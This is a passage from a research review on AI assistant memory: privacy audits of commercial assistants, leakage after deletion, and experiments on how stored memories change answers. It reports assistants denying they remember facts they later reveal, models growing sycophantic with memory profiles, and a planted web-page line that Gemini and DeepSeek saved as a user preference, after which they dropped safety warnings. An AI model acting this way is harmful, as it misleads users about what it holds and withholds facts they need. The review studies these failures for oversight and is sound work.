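- a direct question about each attribute, asking whether the assistant remembered it and, if so, what it was
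- indirect prompts, which set a task that needed the fact, started a sentence for the assistant to complete, or invented an urgent reason for needing the answer

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compared the answers with the true values. The leakage rate is

$$LR = \frac{n_l}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_l$ the number that revealed the true value. Saying "yes, I remember that" without giving the value didn't count, and neither did a wrong value. Two people labelled 500 answers by hand, and GPT-4.1 matched their agreed labels 99% of the time.

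Jarin and colleagues used a looser standard, counting an attribute as stored if it appeared even once, on the memory page or in any answer to a broad or direct question. By this standard, ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 attributes after ordinary chats, and Claude had stored 26. Yet ChatGPT revealed the true value in only 35% of its answers to direct questions. A user who asks once and doesn't get a stored fact could get it by asking again.

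### What the memory page left out

The table gives the share of attributes that each product's memory page listed after ordinary chats, and the share that the assistant revealed when asked directly. The auditors had deleted the chats but kept the memory store. The gaps are in percentage points.

| | On the memory page | Drawn out by direct questions | Gap after ordinary chats | Gap after pasted text |
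|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 | 42.2 |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Mean | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 | 25.5 |

On average, the page listed about half of what the assistant could tell. Gemini's zero is partly by design, since its list is only for information the user asked it to save, but the list still doesn't help a user who wants to know what Gemini can draw on.

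Claude's gap of zero means that its page and its answers contained the same number of attributes, but they weren't all the same attributes. Claude's page listed 21, while the page and the answers together produced 26. Claude therefore revealed about five attributes that its page didn't show, and the page showed some that Claude didn't reveal when asked. ChatGPT revealed 34 attributes that its page didn't show.

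These gaps don't prove that the companies keep a second, hidden memory. Some of ChatGPT's answers may have come from deleted chats that OpenAI hadn't yet permanently removed. Either way, users can't see everything the assistant holds.

After ordinary chats, a broad question revealed 22.9% of the attributes on average, slightly more than the page listed but far fewer than direct questions revealed. The broad question revealed more than the page did for Gemini, Copilot and Replika, but less for ChatGPT (31.3%) and Claude (6.0%). Denials were also unreliable. When asked for the user's birth date, Copilot denied having it, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt. Some assistants revealed that they remembered self-harm only when the auditors gave them a task that required that information. A user who wants to check whether an assistant remembers a sensitive fact would do better to give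 it a task that needs that fact than to ask what it remembers.

### A pasted "remember"

The assistants stored a larger share of attributes in memory from pasted text than from ordinary chats, by 25.3 percentage points for Copilot, 15.7 for Claude, 10.8 for Gemini and 3.6 for ChatGPT. Replika's share was about 12 points lower, judging from the averages. Claude stored no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from ordinary chats, but stored half of them from pasted text. Gemini stored none of the events the researchers classed as sensitive, such as a divorce or a bankruptcy, from ordinary chats, but stored all of them from pasted text.

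This could easily happen by accident. The woman in the running example might paste in an old email to her sister that says "remember I'm still on antidepressants" and ask the assistant to shorten it. The assistant receives her request and the email as text in the same conversation, so it may treat her reminder to her sister as an instruction to itself.

It is hard to say how much of the increase comes from the word "remember", because the pasted text also packed many facts into one message, whereas the ordinary chats spread them over ten or more turns. In a smaller test with 12 attributes, the ordinary chats also included explicit requests to remember, but most assistants still stored more from the pasted text. That suggests the format matters as well as the word, so avoiding "remember" wouldn't much protect someone who pastes in whole documents.

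### Remembered facts in outgoing email

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether a remembered fact could end up in an email. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send emails by itself in their tests. The researchers used accounts that had received pasted text, left all memory on, and counted a leak when a fact reached the recipient without having appeared in the current chat.

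Gemini leaked 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) at least once, and the leakage rate over all attempts was 31.9%. The emails contained a home address, a mother's maiden name, immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers.

The researchers wrote prompts meant to cause leaks, so the 31.9% figure is a poor guide to how often Gemini would leak information in ordinary use. It does show that an assistant's actions can expose its memory to other people. None of the 83 facts appeared on Gemini's memory page, so a user who checked the page before connecting her email would have had no warning.

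### After deleting everything

For the deletion test, the auditors deleted all chats and then all stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the leakage rate with only the chats deleted, and the figure after it is the rate with both deleted. Replika's starting figures are approximate because they come from the reported averages. The last column shows each product's mean rate after deletion.

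| | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, indirect prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, indirect prompts | Mean after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 → 26.7% | 18.2 → 6.4% | 45.5 → 28.3% | 23.9 → 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 26 → 13.4% | 24 → 12.1% | 21 → 17.8% | 19 → 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8 → 23.8% | 14.5 → 13.7% | 33.3 → 1.9% | 20.3 → 2.3% | 10.4% |
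| Gemini | 10.3 → 0.0% | 6.1 → 2.9% | 21.4 → 7.9% | 16.8 → 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1 → 0.6% | 6.9 → 0.3% | 19.4 → 5.0% | 13.9 → 2.5% | 2.1% |

Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini. For ChatGPT, about three quarters of the direct leakage from ordinary chats remained after deletion. Its replies to the auditors could still reveal a user's work visa, history of ulcerative colitis, estrangement from parents and drug use. Replika's replies still revealed a user's suicidal thoughts.

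ChatGPT ranks worst partly because of how the researchers averaged the results. In the last column, direct questions count as much as all three kinds of indirect prompt together. If all four counted equally, Replika would have the highest mean, at 15.3%, and ChatGPT's would be 13.0%.

Copilot's results are the strangest, because deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text, even though the product has a single delete button. Deletion may have failed, or not finished, on the accounts used for ordinary chats. Ohrimenko traced Copilot's recall of a deleted fact to a chat that the user had kept, but here the auditors had deleted the chats too.

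### Could the assistants have been guessing?

The simplest check would have been to put the same questions to new accounts that had never received the facts, but the paper and its appendices report no such accounts. The researchers instead checked that their values were unusual by measuring the probability that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigned to them. That works well for a passport number, but gender, marital status and drinking habits have only a few possible values, so they are easy to guess. With several attempts at each question, some guesses would be right.

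Guessing could explain much of Replika's score. In the tests with pasted text and full deletion, it gave the right answer about mental health every time and about alcohol use roughly 92% of the time, and a companion chatbot might well assume that a troubled user drinks. The paper also gives no deletion steps for Replika, so it isn't clear what the auditors deleted. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for correct answers about ulcerative colitis or a particular work visa. ChatGPT almost certainly kept some information after the auditors deleted it, though the true rate may be lower than 17.8%.

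The 48-hour wait could explain much of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, because the auditors tested Claude after its deadline for removing deleted chats and ChatGPT well before its own. At the time of the audit, Claude's summary was supposed to drop a deleted chat within 24 hours. OpenAI's stated limit for deleting a chat is 30 days, and Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reads the company's help pages as allowing a memory summary to outlast a deleted chat by 30 days. A user might reasonably assume that the company only stores the data during those 30 days, but the audit suggests that ChatGPT could still use some of it in its answers.

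Low scores also call for caution, because an assistant that declines to answer gets the same score as one that has no record. Gemini cited privacy or safety rules in 27.5% of its responses to indirect prompts, and Replika in only 2.5%. Gemini's good result may therefore partly reflect refusals to answer rather than missing records. Gemini's option to delete all memories was also unavailable, so the auditors relied on deleting its chats.

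The effective sample is smaller than 3,800 chat sessions suggests, because all the questions put to one account depend on the same deletion. If that deletion fails, hundreds of answers go wrong together. With only two invented people, one bad deletion could shift a product's score considerably. Free accounts also lack features that could worsen the results, such as Claude's search of past chats on paid plans. OpenAI and Anthropic redesigned their memory systems in June and August, so the ranking of products is already out of date.

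None of the five companies appears to have responded publicly to the findings. Repeating the deletion test with a few untouched accounts and a wait of more than 30 days would settle most of these doubts with little effort.

An audit that relies on questions can also miss records the assistant doesn't mention. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a forensic tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running entirely on a phone. In one experiment, the tool recovered 26 facts the user had shared, while the original chat session could reach only 14, so someone who checked by asking the chatbot would have missed nearly half of them. The method requires access to the phone's data, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work on a cloud service such as ChatGPT.

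## How does a stored memory change the answers?

Reading a memory entry helps a user oversee an assistant only if she can tell how the entry will affect its answers. In one experiment, the entry "Prefers short, simple answers" made all five models tested more likely to leave out a safety warning or another fact that the user needed for a decision. Most people who found that entry on their memory page would probably leave it there because it looks harmless. In other experiments, a single remembered sentence changed which news outlets a model cited, and a profile of the user made some models more likely to agree with claims they should have corrected.

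Some users wouldn't expect a stored memory to affect later chats. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants thought memory lasted only as long as one chat. The later experiments tested only models, so they can't show how often users predict the effects correctly, but some of the effects would be hard for anyone to predict.

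### Measuring the effect of one entry

To measure what an entry does, researchers put the same question to a model many times with the entry in its input and many times without it, change nothing else, and compare the answers. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer has some outcome of interest, such as a missing warning, and 0 if it doesn't. For a question $x$, an entry $m$ and the rest of the store $M$, the effect of the entry is

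$$\Delta = P(Y=1 \mid x,\, M + m) - P(Y=1 \mid x,\, M)$$

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) put 100 everyday questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, twice each, and checked whether the answers contained the facts the user needed. When the memory held only background facts about the user, 16% of the answers lacked at least one critical fact. When it also held the line "Prefers short, simple answers", 64% did, an increase of about 47 percentage points (the rounded rates differ by 48).

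These rates also show why a user can learn so little from a single pair of answers. Suppose they applied to one question, which she asked once with the entry and once without. There would be a 54% chance that only the answer with the entry was incomplete, a 6% chance that only the answer without it was incomplete, and a 40% chance that both were complete or both incomplete. She would often miss even this very large effect. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the same line raised the rate of incomplete answers from 4% to 12%. By the usual statistical formula, a tester would need about 180 answers with it and 180 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, far more than anyone will collect by hand.

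A good experiment also includes an irrelevant memory for comparison, because adding any text to a model's input can change its answers. Three irrelevant lines raised Gemini's rate of incomplete answers from 16% to 28%. Lines of similar length describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised it to 38%. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole 22-point rise to the description of the user, when only 10 points were beyond the effect of extra text.

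These experiments put the memory directly into the model's input. A commercial assistant may not retrieve every stored memory for each question, and a memory it doesn't retrieve can't affect the answer.

### A preference for short answers

Each of Cahyono's scenarios involves something the user needs to know but doesn't ask about. In one, the assistant remembers that the user has a portable petrol generator and an attached garage. A storm has cut the power, and the user asks where to set up the generator to keep it out of the rain. A complete answer must warn against running it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide, and tell the user to keep it away from doors and windows. Two language models judged the answers, and Cahyono counted a fact as missing only if both marked it absent.

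The table gives the percentage of answers that lacked at least one critical fact.

| | Background facts only | Three irrelevant lines added | "Prefers short, simple answers" added | After reading a page with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 28% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 6% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 14% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 12% | 5% |
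| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 14% | 3% |

When the stated preference was in memory, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers, depending on the model, gave no sign that anything was missing. If an answer is true but leaves out the warning, the user has no false statement to check against another source.

In the last column, the preference came from a web page instead of the user. Cahyono inserted one line addressed to AI assistants into a news article, and the user asked for a two-line summary of the article. The model then wrote its own memory notes. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line as the user's preference every time, in notes such as "Prefers very short answers and does not want warnings, caveats or extra details." With a planted preference like this in memory, Gemini's entire answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku never saved the line, and GPT-6 Luna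 never saved the part about warnings.

A memory page would help here, since a user who read that note would probably realise it wasn't hers. She would have more trouble spotting a milder version that Cahyono also planted, which asked only for short, simple answers. Gemini and DeepSeek saved that version every time too, and it harmed the answers about as much as the same preference did when it came from the user.

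A remembered preference for brevity can also lead a model to make choices for the user. In twenty of the scenarios, the choice depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to take two young children to Edinburgh by train or by plane. With only background facts in memory, the models picked an option without setting out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When the preference for brevity was added, that share was 38% for Gemini, 33% for DeepSeek, and 3% to 15% for the other three models.

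Cahyono also tested a version in which the user never states a preference. While getting help with an unrelated task, such as organising a garage, she mentions that she gets anxious and is hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually recorded this as a general trait, and the rate of incomplete answers in later chats on other subjects rose by 3 to 14 points. But when Cahyono compared these answers with those given after the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 points. For the other models, much of the rise may have come from having any earlier chat in memory.

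The facts are missing mainly because the answers are shorter and have less room for warnings. Under the brevity line, Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across the five models, remembered cues made incomplete answers 14 points more common overall, but only 3 points more common among answers of the same length. A short answer can still include the important part. In one 23-word answer to the generator question, Gemini told the user to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house and garage.

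One partial remedy is to instruct the assistant to include anything that could change the user's decision, and to admit in one line when details are missing. Cahyono tested this with a memory of an anxious user who prefers brevity, combined with a request to keep the answer simple. Unannounced omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers for every model, but 58% of Gemini's answers still lacked a critical fact, down from 68%. Gemini's rate fell to 44% when the model listed the essential points before seeing the user's profile and then wrote the short answer around them. A user could add a similar line to her custom instructions, so that she would at least know when to ask for more.

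It isn't clear how much harm the missing facts would do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each reply, between 20% and 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the assistant had in memory. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge that a person may not be able to fill. Cahyono did not test human readers. A language model wrote the scenarios, and no subject experts checked them. The five models are also inexpensive, so stronger models might fit more of what matters into a short answer.

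### Preferred outlets and political identity

A one-line memory can affect stronger models too, at least when they choose sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Each model answered each question ten times with no memory and ten times with each of nine kinds of memory, for 3,000 answers in all. Because the articles stayed the same, any difference had to come from how the model used them.

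One of the memories was "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." It had no detectable effect, so the mere presence of a memory can't explain the other results.

The largest effects came from a stored sentence saying that the user likes to read a particular outlet. The chance that this outlet was among the first three sources cited rose by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist outlets and by 39 for right-leaning ones. With a right-leaning outlet in memory, GPT-6 Astra cited it among the first three sources in 78% of answers, up from 24%. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the preferred outlet mainly moved up in their citations.

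Hagar measured political balance as the number of right-leaning sources among the first three minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited. The score runs from −1 to 1. A memory that the user identifies as a Republican raised it by 0.125, roughly the same as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user identifies as a Democrat lowered it by 0.035, which was indistinguishable from no effect in the main comparison. The models' citations already leaned left, which may have left less room for the score to fall.

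Another memory described a user who distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It shifted citations to the right about as much as Republican identity did. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article containing the false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and someone working on such a theory might want to see it. The memory combines distrust with an interest in the theory, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

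A user could easily predict that naming a favourite newspaper would make the assistant cite it more often, but other effects are harder to predict. Hagar found that the memory "The user works as a college professor" caused no significant shift in the sources, though someone who knew that American professors mostly vote Democrat might expect a shift to the left. The memory about media distrust more than doubled Opus's use of the misleading articles but had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the three OpenAI models did not cite those articles under any condition. To predict what an entry will do, a user would need to know which model will use it, and the company may replace that model next month.

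Hagar built the test system from open software so that every input was visible. It is not a copy of ChatGPT or Claude, and five questions are a small sample. Real memories are also longer and messier than one sentence, which could make any single entry affect the answers less.

### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists better use of memory among several changes that may together have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase (highlighted by Willison, 2025).

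Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether context from real conversations makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 US college students put their everyday questions to a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, both with and without these profiles. The conflicts were adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

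Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Memory profiles raised its rate by 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. For the three models that changed, the students' full conversations had much smaller effects, of 2 to 12 points, even though they included everything in the profiles. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. If so, deleting entries would do less than changing the product's instructions for using them.

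*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that stored memories affect answers to factual questions. In its tests, the user expresses a mistaken belief, for example that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks a neutral question on the subject. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly with no memory, but only 56% to 63% when any of seven memory programs supplied the user's earlier remarks. Answers that matched the user's mistake rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%.

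When the researchers asked DeepSeek "Are you sure?" to make it reconsider its answers, its average performance across all their tasks fell by 10% to 28%, depending on the memory set-up. A user who suspects that a remembered opinion has influenced an answer would do better to ask again in a chat without memory.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, each followed by a claim that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. The claim alone lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding a description of the user's age, education, personality and so on barely changed this, with drops of 15 and 16 points. The models didn't systematically agree with the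 wrong answer more often when they had the description.

The two results are compatible because the memories contain different things. In MemSyco-Bench, the memory is the mistaken belief, and the comparison answers come from a model that never received it. Kelley and Riedl's models received the mistaken belief in both conditions, and the description of the user was unrelated to the question. A remembered mistake can therefore bias an answer towards it, much as a mistake in the current message does. Knowing that the user is a retired extravert doesn't make a model more likely to accept a mistaken claim about the law.

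The results on personal advice are harder to reconcile. Kelley and Riedl used the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues and also chose posters whom readers had blamed. They found that the descriptions made the answers warmer and more hesitant but didn't change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. On a separate set of advice questions, the descriptions made models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem.

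Several differences could explain this. Kelley and Riedl assigned invented people to the questions at random and gave no instruction to personalise. They also asked for answers of about 250 words, while Jain and colleagues allowed only 75. In a very short answer, a sentence of sympathy may replace the only sentence of criticism.

A larger experiment by researchers at Meta supports the idea that the match between the profile and the question matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,298 messages, each written to lead a model to agree with a particular invented person when it shouldn't. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference, which fits Kelley and Riedl's result with randomly assigned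 people. The right profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

The evidence that memory can increase sycophancy is good, but the 45-point figure is a poor guide to current assistants because it comes from a 2025 model, ten scenarios and very short answers. Some newer models in these studies showed almost no change in sycophancy.

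### When a correction leaves the old version in place

A user who finds a harmful entry may try to correct it by telling the assistant the new facts. Suppose the woman in the running example has recovered and tells her assistant in September that she now wants a demanding senior role. If the system adds this as a new entry without removing "User wants less stressful work", the store holds both. When she next asks about job interviews, a search by similarity is likely to return both entries, because both are about what she wants from work. Similarity to a question doesn't indicate which entry is current. The model therefore receives two conflicting statements, and it can follow the wrong one or compromise between the two.

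Xiang and colleagues tested how stored memories affect a model's answers when users have changed their preferences. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the memory program A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. With another program, Mem0, accuracy was 53% when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both. The old preference may not account for the whole gap, because the cases in which Mem0 retrieved only the new one may have been easier for other reasons.

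A better model helps a great deal. With the same A-Mem program, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 73% of the time but still followed the outdated preference in 24% of cases. A correction is therefore safer when it overwrites the old text, as editing an entry on a settings page usually does, than when it adds a later statement and leaves the old one in place. Even after an overwrite, the assistant may find the old preference by searching past chats.

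### Can a user find out which memory mattered?

A list of sources, such as the one ChatGPT shows under some answers, can point a user to a memory entry she had forgotten. But an entry can be in the model's input without changing the answer. Hagar's houseplant was in the input every time and made no detectable difference, so listing it would be accurate but wouldn't help a user wondering why she was getting certain news sources. The list also can't show what the answer would have contained without an entry, so a user who saw "Prefers short, simple answers" listed under the generator advice still wouldn't know that a warning was missing.

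The model's written reasoning, where a product shows it, is sometimes more informative. Cahyono reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro had a memory of an anxious user, 61% to 78% of its reasoning texts included a decision to leave something out because of who the user was. The figure for GPT-6 Luna was about 1%, although its answers also omitted critical facts with some of the same memories. Luna provides only summaries of its reasoning, so a summary that doesn't mention such a decision is weak evidence that memory didn't affect the answer.

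Software can run the with-and-without comparison automatically. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*, use it to decide whether an assistant should save a memory in the first place. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian. ConMem writes three test questions: one where the memory should help, one where it shouldn't matter, and one where using it could go wrong, such as a request for a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. A model answers each question with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which is which, and a second judge decides whether the memory caused the difference. Each question then gets a score $c_i$, and ConMem takes the average:

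$$\text{score} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}{3}$$

If the false note worsened the answers to the first and third questions and didn't affect the second, the scores would be −1, 0 and −1.5. ConMem would discard the note because the average, −0.83, is negative.

Zhang and colleagues compared ConMem's decisions with those of real users on 1,079 memories, and the decisions matched 75% of the time. Users wanted to keep 72% of the memories, so a program that saved everything would have done almost as well. ConMem caught only 39% of the memories that users didn't want stored. It did worst on true facts that the assistant might apply in the wrong situation, catching 4 of 31. Users would also find the effects of these memories hardest to foresee, because nothing in them looks wrong.

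Without the second judge, agreement with users fell to 55%, which suggests that many differences between two answers are unrelated to the memory.

ConMem doesn't explain anything to users, but a company could adapt its method to do so. A memory page could show, beside each entry, how the assistant would answer a few typical questions with and without it. Those examples would give users a concrete basis for predicting how the entry affects other answers, although three or four would rarely include a case like the generator in the garage.

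Tracing an answer back to the entry responsible takes more computation. Dash and colleagues found about 32 saved memories per user. Explaining a single reply by leaving out each memory in turn would take 330 answers, with ten for each of the 32 reduced sets and ten for the full set. Even that could fail when two entries carry the same information. If "User is leaving her job because of depression" and "User wants less stressful work" are each enough to steer the assistant away from demanding jobs, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither affected the answer.

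## Why does information survive deletion?

A fact can survive in four ways after a user deletes the record of it. Another copy may exist elsewhere, a summary may repeat the fact, the storage software may hide the record instead of erasing it, or other records may imply the fact. In one experiment, a small language model could still give about two thirds of the codes that researchers had deleted, because summaries had repeated them. In another, an assistant could answer questions about only 10% of the secrets its user had asked it to forget, but the records left in its memory were enough to work out 44% of the secrets.

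Jarin and colleagues found that some commercial assistants still revealed deleted facts, but the team could only question the assistants, so it couldn't tell where the facts had come from. Other researchers have tested memory systems whose stores they could read, so they could trace a surviving fact to its source.

### A second copy

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for memory, chats, files and connected apps. The woman in the running example therefore has to find each copy of the information herself. If she also mentioned her depression in April while asking about sleep, deleting the March chat leaves the April one.

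Memory systems also make their own copies of information. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems can forget something when a user asks them to in conversation. They generated 50 long conversations containing 135 such requests and ran them through six memory systems with three language models. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, even under role play or trick prompts, while keeping unrelated memories and remaining able to learn a similar fact later. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two of the 135, and most passed on none. Some still revealed the fact in response to simple tricks, while others deleted far more than the user had asked. Both counted as failures, so the results don't show that 98.5% of the facts leaked.

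### A summary that repeats the fact

Deleting every copy of the user's own words still leaves whatever the system wrote from them. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how much a model can recover from such derived records by running each test on two matched agents, each a language model with a memory store. One agent received a message containing an invented code. The test software copied the message into a summary and then deleted the original. The other agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. The researchers then asked both agents for the code and calculated

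$$\Delta\text{Rec} = \text{Rec}_{\text{forget}} - \text{Rec}_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\text{Rec}_{\text{forget}}$ is the share of codes that the exposed agents gave exactly, and $\text{Rec}_{\text{clean}}$ is the share given by the agents that had never received them. Subtracting the second share removes lucky guesses.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the exposed agents gave 136 of 200 deleted codes (68%) when asked a single direct question, and the matched agents gave none. On another 200 codes, with unfamiliar names and wording, the exposed agents gave 128 (64%) and the matched agents again gave none. The codes must have come from the summaries, because deletion left nothing to recover when the memory held only original messages.

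Models could recover a code even when no complete copy of it survived. In a follow-up, each code had a region, a word and a number, so one might look like NORTH-FALCON-482. The memory kept the three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them, but never the whole code. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, while the matched agents again scored zero. The table gives results for two sets of 104 codes.

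| | Whole code in memory | Three separate parts | Number missing | Derived records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54%, 59% | 82%, 62% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 72% | 99%, 86% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96%, 97% | 92%, 92% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

When the number was missing, no model could produce the whole code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in at least 66% of cases. A test for complete codes alone would have counted all of these cases as successful deletions.

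The last column shows the results when the software also deleted everything it had written from the deleted message. Recovery also fell to zero in the main experiment once the software deleted every summary that drew on the message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This worked because the software kept a complete record of which earlier items went into each summary, known as provenance. Without that record, a system would have to guess which summaries to delete.

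An agent that reveals a deleted code may also save it again. In one test, Qwen could repeat 64 of the 76 codes it had recovered in a new session if the software blocked it from saving them, and all 76 if it could save them. The effect was small or absent for Mistral, and the counts fell slightly for Phi-3. Still, this is one more reason to check a deletion in a temporary chat.

The two-thirds figure is weak evidence of how often real summaries preserve a secret, because Saleh and colleagues' software built each summary by joining the original messages word for word, which guaranteed that the code was included. The experiment measures how readily a model gives out a code that is still in its memory. The models were small, and the software put the whole memory into their input. An invented code is also easier to score than a fact about someone's health, which a summary could rephrase.

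In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) provide part of the missing evidence by having language models write the summaries. They replayed long conversations between two people and planted secrets in them, such as a new door code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a summary or an extracted fact for 14 of 35 secrets, and mentioned the subject of 22. In a larger run, a model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71. Better summarisers may therefore leave more information behind, since a good summary keeps specific details.

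The woman's depression would be harder to trace than a door code, because a summary can express it in other words. Ohrimenko notes that deleting a chat, a message or a saved fact doesn't remove these rewordings. Some experimental systems record where information came from to find them.

### Entries that the software only hides

A deleted record may remain in the assistant's files even when the assistant can no longer find it. Many search indexes link each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the best match. Removing an entry could break the paths that run through it. Many databases therefore mark the entry as deleted and leave it out of search results instead of removing it, which engineers call soft deletion.

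In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, an open-source database, and deleted 500 of them with its normal delete command. ChromaDB then returned nothing for those articles, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. FAISS, a software library for searching embeddings, had no delete command for the type of index they tested. A third product, Weaviate, used more disk space after the deletion than before, which suggests the entries stayed, though the researchers couldn't read its files directly.

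A program trained for the purpose can sometimes turn an embedding back into approximate text. From the hidden embeddings of 98 biographies, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places. From 1,000 invented medical records, they recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses. The method recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes until they retrained the program on medical text, and it did poorly on OpenAI's embeddings. A thief who copied an index would therefore need a program suited to both the text and the embedding model, but could keep the copy until someone built a better program.

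Ordinary databases leave traces of deleted data too. After Ameur and colleagues deleted their 35 planted secrets in the usual way, all 35 were still in the raw files, because the database doesn't immediately overwrite the space that deleted rows occupied. They also found that the delete function in the memory program Mem0 copies the deleted memory's text into a history table.

The traces that deletion leaves in raw files are a separate problem from summaries. Ameur and colleagues encrypted each record with its own key and destroyed the key on deletion. This made the traces unreadable, but 22 of the 35 secrets still leaked through records the model had written.

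For the woman, leftover files are a risk mainly if someone steals them, obtains them through a court or has access to them as a company employee. The assistant doesn't ordinarily use their text in its answers. But a hidden entry can affect a search, because the search may pass through it on the way to other entries. When Chakraborttii and colleagues searched near deleted entries, soft deletion and true removal produced different result sets 95% of the time. The effect is probably much smaller for questions on other subjects. In principle, though, a hidden entry for the March chat could change which of her other memories the assistant finds, and she would have no practical way to notice.

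### Harmless records that imply the fact

Suppose the woman once asked her assistant to move an appointment with Dr Ruiz. In another chat, she compared local doctors, and the list described Dr Ruiz as a specialist in depression. In a third, she pasted an email whose signature gave the same specialty. None of these records mentions that she has depression, but the appointment together with either the list or the email strongly suggests it. If she deletes the March chat and the list, the appointment and the email remain.

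In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 456 secrets of this kind. They planned the dialogue for 15 invented scenarios and had a language model phrase it. Each scenario is a conversation history of about 2,900 messages over one to three months. On average, a secret has about eight evidence messages that support it without stating it, and 27 others that resemble the evidence but don't support the secret. No single evidence message reveals the secret, but there are about 16 combinations per secret that contain just enough messages to imply it.

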